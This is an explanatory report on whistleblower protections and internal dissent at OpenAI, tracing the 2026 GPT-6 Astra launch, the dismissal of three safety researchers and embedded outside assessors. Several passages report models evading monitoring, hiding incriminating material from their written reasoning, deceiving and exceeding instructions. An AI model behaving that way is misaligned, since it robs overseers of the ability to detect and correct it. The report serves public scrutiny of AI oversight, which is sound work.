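Employees do not have to use the Integrity Line before reporting to an outside authority. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's Attorney General or to a federal authority, and lets them use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. An older state law protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, including SB 53. OpenAI's policy allows staff to go to outside authorities without telling the company. The policy includes Congress among these authorities, although the Institute for Law & AI thinks SB 53's phrase "federal authority" may not cover it.

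If OpenAI punishes a covered employee for a protected report, the employee can sue, which is much stronger protection than a promise in a company policy. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence.

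The act's protections have gaps. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel, but protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation is real. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this part of the act. The act also doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify who made a report, or protect anyone who goes to the press. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of the act, so a lawsuit by the employee is the more serious threat to a company of OpenAI's size.

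In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, one critic said that lawmakers had narrowed the protections to "only certain people" and certain kinds of threat. The criticism is fair for the rules on catastrophic risk, but "illusion" overstates it, because the act shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that much depends on how the state interprets the text. Koch is one of AIWI's leaders, so the two assessments are not independent of each other.

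It is uncertain how the state would respond to a report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene over a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law. OpenAI is a partial exception, because the Attorney General can also enforce the 2025 memorandum. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed.

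### Staff in Europe

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps companies show compliance with the EU's AI Act, takes a broader approach. Its passage on a healthy risk culture describes staff being able to challenge decisions about systemic risk as a good sign. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists other examples, including giving staff enough independence to assess risks without bias and having internal reporting channels that people use and that the company responds to properly.

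That last example is a better test than whether a hotline exists, because a year without reports may mean that everything is going well or that nobody trusts the line. These are examples of good practice, but they don't give anyone the right to a reply or a second hearing. A European regulator could ask OpenAI how it meets them. A SAG member could cite them when asking the Chair to pass on an objection, though the Chair could still refuse.

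EU whistleblower law gives OpenAI's staff in Europe stronger rights, which OpenAI sets out in an appendix to its policy. The company may not reveal a whistleblower's identity to anyone beyond authorized staff without the whistleblower's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. The protection extends to former employees, job applicants and contractors. It also covers going public in limited circumstances, for instance if the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. OpenAI makes no equivalent promise about consent to its staff in California, though it could do so voluntarily.

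### One of the three files a report

In the invented case, the chief executive has approved a public launch in three weeks. One of the three SAG members who wanted to limit the launch to vetted laboratories decides to use the Integrity Line.

The member first has to decide whether to stay anonymous. Only seven people took part in the SAG's discussion and only three objected, so a report that describes the split most likely came from one of three people. The member could use only facts from the Safeguards Report, which more people have read, but could not then tell Compliance that the group was divided. If the member signs the report and leadership later drops them from the SAG, it will be harder for the company to claim that it did not know who had complained. All three objectors could also sign, which would make it more awkward to single out any one of them.

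The member signs alone and writes:

> I am raising an AI Safety Concern and making a disclosure under SB 53. Expert testers obtained dangerous biological help from this model four times in 300 hours, and monitoring missed one of them. Nobody has tested how easily a banned user can open a new account. Three SAG members opposed a public launch for these reasons. Please find out whether the chief executive knew this before approving the launch. The SAG has already considered the matter, so please send this report, unedited, to the SSC before the launch.

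This Integrity Line report raises the question of whether the decision-maker had enough information, which Compliance is supposed to answer. It doesn't require Compliance to decide whether missing one attempt in four is acceptable. It also puts the minority's reasons into a dated record that Compliance has to track, whether or not the SAG's own record mentions them.

Compliance could close the case if it learns that the chief executive had read the full Safeguards Report and concludes that the right person made an informed decision. It could send the concern back to the SAG, where the Chair has already sided with the majority. It could also send the concern to the SSC, where the directors can ask for the missing test, which would be the best result for the member. OpenAI's policy permits all three responses, and the member may never learn why Compliance chose the one it did.

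Timing is the bigger problem because OpenAI has set no deadline for the safety track. Even if SB 53 applies, the first monthly update and the quarterly report to directors could both arrive after the launch. The member should therefore ask Compliance for a decision date in writing and send the same page directly to Kolter, rather than wait for an answer through the line.

If Compliance closes the case, the member can still go to the Attorney General. The model's help with biological weapons fits the first of the act's three routes, and the figures come from OpenAI's own testing, which is good evidence of reasonable cause. But OpenAI could argue that the danger is not "specific and substantial", because a novice would do worse than the expert testers and nobody knows how many banned users would return. The missing test, the member's main complaint, also makes the danger harder to prove. The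 member would have a simpler case if OpenAI falsely stated in public that its monitoring had caught every successful attempt. An employee with reasonable cause to think the statement broke SB 53 could report it without showing that anyone was likely to die.

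## Following one decision through the process: the Astra model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, just under four weeks after warning that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had never placed a model at that level before, so Astra is the best public test of how version 2 of the Preparedness Framework works under pressure. Because OpenAI published its reasoning during the process, outsiders can reconstruct the dates and most of the reasons, but they can learn very little about who made the decision and almost nothing about who disagreed with it.

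### Four steps in four weeks

The table draws on OpenAI's posts of 7 August and 1 September, its launch-day *Safety overview* (2026), and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the detailed test report released with the model.

| Date (2026) | Step | Who decided, in OpenAI's words | Reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | First warning: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical capability | "Us" | Test results from the past few days and expert assessments |
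| 1 September | Threshold judgment: Astra meets Critical | "We" | Further tests and trials led by experts |
| 1 September | Safeguards judgment: good enough for release | "We"; two days later, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and OpenAI leadership | Several weeks of strengthening and testing the protections |
| 3 September | Release | "We" | The safeguards judgment |

OpenAI mentions no internal disagreement at any of these steps, either in the posts or in the system card's chapter on preparedness.

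OpenAI made its first judgment quickly, writing on 7 August that it had reached its conclusion "last night". The SAG normally uses a Capabilities Report to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but OpenAI mentioned neither the report nor the group. The SAG may have met that evening, used the fast track for urgent risks, or learned of the conclusion the next morning. A decision made overnight leaves hardly any time to write an objection. That probably did little harm here, because OpenAI chose the cautious option and anyone who thought the warning premature had three more weeks to object.

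A SAG member could reasonably have argued that Astra was still a High model and that labeling it Critical would needlessly slow useful work. One of version 2's two routes to Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems. In OpenAI's own trials, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, but Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI published both sets of results in the system card without explaining how anyone weighed them against each other.

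OpenAI does name the deciders for the safeguards judgment, in one sentence of the card. It wrote that the internal Safeguards Report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. This shows that the SAG made a recommendation, so leadership did not use its power to decide without one. The sentence most naturally means that the group recommended the launch, but it could also mean that only leadership found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI gives no date, vote or separate account of the SAG's reasons, and does not specify whether "leadership" was Sam Altman or a delegate.

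A member who opposed the launch would also have had good evidence to cite. Some of Astra's safeguards monitor its written reasoning for signs of unauthorized behaviour, but OpenAI disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating material out of that reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had little testing time and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. OpenAI replied that the evasion appeared largely in tests where researchers had told the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier model.

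Version 2 gives this objection some support. It lists a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards in a table of risks that OpenAI is still researching. For any model at High or Critical, it suggests requiring a safeguards case that holds up despite that ability. A SAG member could have cited that line and asked to wait until the institute had finished. That would have been a modest request, and asking for further evaluation is one of the three findings the SAG can make. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone made this request.

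OpenAI then released the model in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber capabilities for a smaller group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

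A divided SAG might choose a staged release as a compromise, but a unanimous one could easily have chosen the same plan, since OpenAI already ran an access program for cybersecurity specialists. In the invented four-to-three case, the minority wanted something similar, a launch to vetted laboratories only.

### The committee's reported final say

OpenAI's launch posts don't mention the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but some press reports, such as one by the Chinese technology outlet CNMO on 10 September, say the committee has the final decision on releasing new models, including Astra. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes the role more loosely, as governance over safety practices at the for-profit company, which is close to the OpenAI Foundation's own wording. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told O'Brien in 2025 that it could request delays,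 which is a weaker power still.

These descriptions are compatible, but they would mean different things to a dissenter. If Astra needed the committee's approval, somebody had to present the case for release to the directors, who could then ask whether any SAG member objected. If the committee could have stopped the launch but didn't, the directors may have had no meeting at which to ask. The agreement with California promises the SSC an approval right over safety matters, which suggests that Astra needed its approval. But OpenAI mentions no approval by the committee in the launch posts or in the card's chapter on preparedness, though that chapter does name the SAG and leadership. The omission is odd if the committee made the final decision.

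The committee that could have ruled on Astra did not yet include the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who joined six days after the launch. According to CNMO, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, and OpenAI did not respond to journalists' questions about where he stood.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

For Critical models, Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The same requirement appears for all three areas of risk that the framework tracks.

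OpenAI says that on 7 August it paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, it reported that some Astra training and testing met the requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold.

OpenAI also paused this kind of training for two weeks on its latest models, including some of Astra's training. This pause does not seem to count as the halt, because OpenAI attributes it to the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. It would presumably have happened even if Astra had scored badly on every cyber test.

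On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI wrote in its post announcing the restart that the new safety and security requirements were by then in place. It published the post four days after the restart, and in it first declared that Astra had reached Critical.

OpenAI has two defences against the charge that it broke its own rule. One is that on 7 August it knew only that Astra might be Critical, so the duty to halt did not yet apply, and that it had the safeguards by the time it made the designation on 1 September. The other is that the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, not until it has built them. OpenAI listed stricter controls in the same post as the first warning, so on this view the halt could have begun and ended on the same day.

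The first defence is weak. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, and it could not rule this out for Astra. Version 2 also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. The second defence is better because it follows the wording of the text, but a list of measures is not obviously a standard. Version 2 has several pages of illustrative safeguards and security practices for High models and no equivalent for Critical ones, and on 18 August OpenAI was still putting its stronger requirements into effect.

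OpenAI stopped the activities it considered unsafe, and those may well have been the most important ones to stop, but it is unclear whether it was obliged to halt completely. That ambiguity would make it harder for an employee to argue for a complete halt. If OpenAI can set the standard when it has to apply it, and can also choose when to declare that a model has crossed the threshold, the instruction to halt will seldom stop anything leadership wants to continue.

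It is also unclear who approved the pauses, the new requirements and the restart, all of which OpenAI attributed to "we". Under version 2, leadership makes all final decisions, so the chief executive or a delegate presumably approved the restart, perhaps after advice from the SAG. The system card names the group only in a sentence about the public launch, so it does not settle the matter. An employee who thought 28 August was too early would not have known from OpenAI's published rules whose decision to challenge.

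### The update that had not arrived

In the same version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold "under our Preparedness Framework", it linked those words to the April 2025 announcement of version 2. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 had not replaced version 2.

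OpenAI wrote in its 18 August post that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two weeks later, it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient under the current framework.

This is less damning than it sounds, because "expect" is weaker than "will" and no one could have planned when Astra's test results would arrive. When staff find a dangerous capability, they should secure the model before revising the policy, and OpenAI did adopt tighter controls than version 2 describes. Delaying those controls until a committee had agreed on the wording would deserve more criticism.

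The missing update still made it harder for potential dissenters to argue their case. An updated framework could have contained tests for Critical safeguards, such as how often monitoring must catch a model that tries to hide, and a SAG member could then have shown that Astra failed one. Without such tests, the group had to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the same wording it uses for High models, even though OpenAI defines the Critical danger as having no ready precedent. A member who doubted the safeguards had no specific test to cite if colleagues disagreed.

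Going ahead without the update didn't require anyone's approval, and no one seems to have given it. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and leadership decides on them, but if nobody finishes a proposal, there is no decision to make and no recommendation for a member to oppose. The only regular occasion for raising the problem is the review that OpenAI promises to hold at least once a year. The first was due by April 2026, four months before Astra, and OpenAI could have held it without changing the text.

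### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which gathers evidence for the SAG, at the end of July. If that is correct, the reorganization came about a week before the first warning. TNW's summary of the report said that nobody appeared to have lost a job and that OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a share sale.

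TNW published OpenAI's denial at the top of its article the next day and conceded that it should have asked for comment beforehand. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

Both accounts describe separate people in charge of separate risks, so they differ only on whether those people still form a team. OpenAI may mean that the team keeps its name, its staff and its reporting line to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. That could be true even if nobody below Jain still works on all the risks together. The spokesperson mentioned several research leaders but no one who leads the whole team, which fits the newspaper's account slightly better.

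The choice between a joint team and separate owners would matter to the SAG mainly when one risk affects another. Version 2 gives the example of a model that is good at cyberattacks and can also work for long periods without direction. Such a model might get past OpenAI's own technical safeguards, and the company could then lose its ability to track every other risk. A cyber specialist might report the skill as a cyber result, while a biology specialist might go on trusting test results from systems the model could now tamper with. If they worked in a joint team, one of them would have a fair chance of noticing the problem before the Capabilities Report reached the SAG. With separate owners, the SAG would have to make the connection itself, using reports by people who may never have discussed it.

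Testers would also have fewer chances to challenge each other's work. Colleagues on one team see each other's results and can object to them. If biology and cyber staff work apart, a biologist who would have doubted a cyber test may never hear of it, and the SAG receives a report that looks unanimous because few people could have disagreed.

Splitting the work has advantages. Specialists who sit with the engineers building a safeguard will probably find its faults sooner, and a central team can develop blind spots of its own. Jain can also combine the evidence. Somebody clearly did so for Astra, since the system card covers biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement in one chapter and explains which safeguards they share. But this arrangement depends heavily on Jain. Under version 2, the SAG oversees the framework in partnership with the head of safety, who now also manages the leaders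 producing the evidence. A tester can easily get doubts to the SAG if Jain shares them, but would otherwise have to bypass the person who runs the whole safety organization.

None of this would violate version 2, which never required a Preparedness team. It is also unknown whether the reorganization, if it happened, affected Astra's evaluation. OpenAI reached its first warning within days of the results, so the change does not seem to have slowed that judgment.

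### What outsiders can and cannot establish

An outsider can establish that the SAG made a recommendation on Astra's safeguards and that leadership found them sufficient. OpenAI also published the main grounds for doubt: the model was skilled at evading monitors, the institute had not finished its tests, and Irregular did not see any attack succeed against a fully hardened target. Publishing the facts that a dissenter would have used counts in the company's favour, and it makes it less likely that leadership was unaware of them.

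OpenAI's published account would read the same whether every SAG member supported the launch or nearly half opposed it, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone dissented. They also do not know whether the group judged the threshold, whether it advised on restarting training, or whether the SSC voted. They cannot apply any of the four tests for whether a dissent gets a hearing, because each requires knowing that a dissent existed. OpenAI's employees are slightly better off because they can request a summary of the SAG's recommendation, but the summary need not mention a minority view.

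One later edit may reflect disagreement. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card's discussion of how reliably Astra follows its developers' intentions. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and, to reduce confusion, removed a chart comparing models on a related measure. Someone evidently thought the first version claimed too much or explained too little. That could have been a tester whose objection before the launch had failed, but it could just as easily have been a reader outside the company.

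OpenAI's next decision was the opposite. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more likely to exceed its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

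The cancellation proves that safety evidence can stop a launch at OpenAI, even shortly before the planned date, but a dissenter may not have been responsible. Jain may have had to overcome people who wanted to release the model, or everyone may have read the same scores and agreed. Outsiders are even less likely to find out than they were with Astra, because version 2 of the framework promises public reasoning only for models that OpenAI deploys. If an objection did succeed in September, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish it.

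## What happened to staff who objected

OpenAI staff whose objections became public have fared very differently. In July 2026, hundreds of them joined senior colleagues in signing a petition, and the company expressed support within about a day. Several people who took safety concerns to directors or worked closely with outside experts lost their jobs, although OpenAI says it dismissed them for other reasons.

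### The disputes of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems smarter than humans. He wrote an internal memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some members of the board. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information.

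In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said human resources had formally warned him for sending the memo to the board. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him it had fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

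Aschenbrenner's case is the closest public precedent for a dissenter who writes directly to OpenAI's directors. He says OpenAI formally warned him for sharing a memo with the board, then held the memo against him when it fired him in April 2024. Four months before the firing, OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework (Beta) to keep the board informed.

Other staff complained about the testing of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was one of the first models the company assessed under the Beta. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. Anonymous sources told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Nobody has shown that the tests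 missed a serious danger, so the dispute is about whether the rushed tests were good enough.

People who left had a separate reason to keep quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents containing the provision and his signature. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

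Some staff objected as they resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, said on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left the same month, suggested that OpenAI was sowing divisions among people with different concerns about AI. Resigning let them speak freely, but they could no longer take part in meetings about the next model.

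The open letter of 4 June 2024, which asked for a "right to warn" about AI, came partly from former employees who had objected to the exit agreements. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current employees all signed anonymously. They asked companies to allow anonymous reporting, to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, which did not address the last request.

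### When staff objected together

In May 2026, OpenAI employees objected to the company's links with Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on US elections). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given it $25 million. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, staff at a tense meeting pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the relationship.

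OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the super PAC on 1 June. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, reports that chief strategy officer Jason Kwon gave employees a preview that day. Staff got a public answer within weeks, but its accuracy is disputed. OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs the super PAC, while Transformer found that one of the super PAC's operatives had described the company as a "corporate funder" with "a say". The case concerned political money, so it shows only that OpenAI's leadership sometimes responds to pressure from staff.

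In the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of several leading AI companies warned that automated AI research could produce systems faster than people could understand or control them. They said competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, covered the petition's publication on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

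The total later rose to 1,171 signatories, 394 of whom worked at OpenAI, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen. OpenAI responded from its official account that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would have to control the pace. It said it hoped to join other developers in a US-led effort to build ways to control it, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

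The petition was easy for OpenAI to support because its signers asked the government for tools and did not ask the company to delay a model. OpenAI did not commit to slowing down in its response. Junior employees could sign knowing that two of their most senior colleagues had done so. The petition is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI treats one tester who thinks next week's launch is unsafe, but it put on record that many of the company's staff doubted whether developers could manage the pace alone.

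### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Jasmine Wang, a program manager, had co-led the company's work on safety cases and, according to the three employees, had coined the term "pacing" that the petition made popular.

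OpenAI said on the day of the report that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", breaking its policies and the trust their work required. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations. It did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation or to communication with METR.

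On 9 October, OpenAI added that it had acted after "a thorough investigation", CBS News reported. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI has not published what any of them did.

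The individual reasons in the table therefore come from the three employees, who say OpenAI gave them when it dismissed them.

| | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR. He says OpenAI told him this verbally, with no details | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still developing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property. He consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents |
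| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which mostly means keeping their written reasoning honest and readable enough for people to catch bad behaviour. He says he did this in discussion with board members and top executives, and understood that senior colleagues supported it. All three deny being the source of a 1 September article in The Information about Astra's design and how hard the model might be to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts.

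The two sides disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information were "clear", whereas the three say the company was still writing its policies for the investigation, which had no precedent. Both could be partly right if OpenAI had a clear general rule about confidential information but none as clear about what its contact person could tell METR. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the relevant policy, which would reveal nothing private about the people it dismissed.

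OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune, but it told NPR that the misconduct went "beyond" work with an outside evaluator. Presumably, then, some of the misconduct did involve that work. This supports Korbak's account of what he heard, though he may still have broken a rule.

Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch took the employees' side in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). They point out that two days before the dismissals, Brockman signed an accord at the White House in which AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators. In their view, OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing it. The timing is awkward for the company, but a promise to share information through agreed channels doesn't allow each employee to decide what to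 share. The piece makes a better case against relying on the company's word, since neither OpenAI nor the people it dismissed have published enough for an outsider to check who is right.

### The October letter and the replies

Korbak, Wang and Balesni could no longer raise the matter as staff, so they published a letter on 8 October. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is addressed to three bodies that they said had oversight responsibility for safety: the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Mission Advisory Council. They did not explain who sits on the council or what it can decide. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework gives the council no role, so a dissenter who copies it in cannot use the framework to demand anything from it.

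They made three main requests:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR.
2. OpenAI and its competitors should not make changes that leave their most advanced models harder to monitor, for as long as safety depends on monitoring.
3. OpenAI should publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and should set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organizations.

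They also asked OpenAI to share the letter widely among staff. They did not ask for their jobs back or for the SSC to investigate their dismissals, although they told the three bodies that the firings were directly relevant to safety oversight.

An unnamed OpenAI research leader responded in an internal memo on 7 October, the day before the letter became public, writing that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. According to NPR, the research leader also wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI repeated its agreement publicly on 9 October and said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

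Those replies came from the company and one of its research leaders. Neither was in the name of the SSC, the SAG or the council, though any of them may have answered privately. This matters because the company had carried out the dismissals, while an answer from the SSC, which Christiano had joined a month earlier, would have come from people who don't report to the chief executive. The SSC could have told the three whether it had seen the evidence against them without publishing any of it.

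### How a dismissal on other grounds discourages dissent

Even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals, it may have frightened the remaining staff, who cannot see those reasons. They know that three colleagues with prominent roles in safety suddenly lost their jobs, and that two of them had investigated the company's worst known incident. Anyone in a similar job has to guess whether the same thing could happen to them.

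Even a mildly pessimistic guess can change what people do. Suppose an employee thought before October that raising a safety objection carried a 1% risk of losing their job. They are now 70% confident that OpenAI's account is correct. They still put the risk at 1% if the account is correct, but at 10% if it is not. Their overall estimate is now 3.7%, nearly four times what it was. These numbers are invented, but they show why a denial that most staff accept may not restore their willingness to speak.

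Unclear disclosure rules add to the problem. A tester who doubts a reassuring result may want to describe it to an evaluator at METR. If the tester no longer knows which details they can share, saying nothing is safest, and a useful warning may never reach anyone who could confirm it. OpenAI's written ban on retaliation is little help because it protects people who report a concern, and the tester was only trying to do their job properly.

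A company can also enforce a rule selectively. If many employees handle documents carelessly but managers check only those who have criticized them, every dismissal will rest on a real violation, but critics will still lose their jobs more often than others. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this. To find out, someone would have to compare how it treated critics and other employees who committed similar violations.

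Aschenbrenner's case looks similar, since OpenAI also accused him of sharing information improperly after he consulted outside researchers. But two cases are too few to show that the company uses confidentiality as a pretext. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they have more opportunities to break confidentiality rules, whether or not anyone dislikes their opinions.

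OpenAI also has a strong reason to enforce those rules against safety staff, who often know how its newest models work and where the safeguards are weakest. If leadership could not trust them with secrets, it would probably share less with them, and future dissenters would have less evidence. OpenAI has to respect the privacy of people it dismisses, which limits how much it can say in its own defence.

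The evidence that staff are now afraid is fairly weak. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, but they are parties to the dispute and gave no figures. Wang's public warning that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next" may itself have frightened some people. Even so, the risk of a chilling effect is serious enough to justify some simple precautions. OpenAI could give dismissed employees specific reasons in writing and ask the SSC to review the dismissal of anyone who works on safety.

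### The cases that never become public

None of this shows how OpenAI usually handles an objection. Disputes tend to become public when somebody resigns, loses a job or talks to a journalist. If a tester persuades the SAG to repeat an experiment, nobody has much reason to write about it. If staff at one company raised 200 concerns a year and settled 195 internally, while staff at another raised ten and settled five, outsiders would hear of five disputes from each, although the first company handles dissent far better.

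The October letter contains some evidence that quiet discussion worked. The employees who wrote it had good reason to criticize OpenAI, yet they said that they could disagree openly until they were dismissed and that the company encouraged them to consult independent experts. Balesni's discussions with directors and executives also suggest that an employee could reach the company's leaders without a formal report.

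But unsuccessful objections can be just as invisible. An employee may raise a concern, get no reply and let it drop, or may decide not to raise it at all. The public cases could therefore make OpenAI look either better or worse than it is.

### Outside assessors inside the company

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations to assess its models from inside the company, which may open another route for dissent. METR is one of the four, so the dismissals did not end its relationship with OpenAI, as the three former employees had feared they would. The others are Transluce; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers; and Goodfire, which examines the inner workings of models.

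Depending on the assessment, these embedded assessors may get access to unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Apollo's team of six will spend four months testing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

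The rules about talking to employees limit how useful the assessors are to a dissenter. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to additional employees.

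Apollo also cannot publish something merely because an employee said it. It must either establish the point independently or have OpenAI confirm it in a formal attestation. This could protect the company from rumours and mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an employee's account of a meeting, which an outsider might have no other way to verify.

Disagreements over publication work in a similar way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses an attestation, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits what Apollo can conclude. The remedy for a dispute is therefore to tell readers about it. Readers who learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something know what to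 ask about, but this remedy is weaker than an appeal to an independent person who could order OpenAI to release the evidence.

Critics say these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. On 12 September, he called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would provide it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said interviews with staff help evaluators find what they have missed.

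OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said it was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that mattered most. That may well be true of the technical material, but an employee can normally talk to colleagues without permission and read what they write to each other. The critics are therefore right that the access isn't "employee-like" in any ordinary sense. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the program, because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible.

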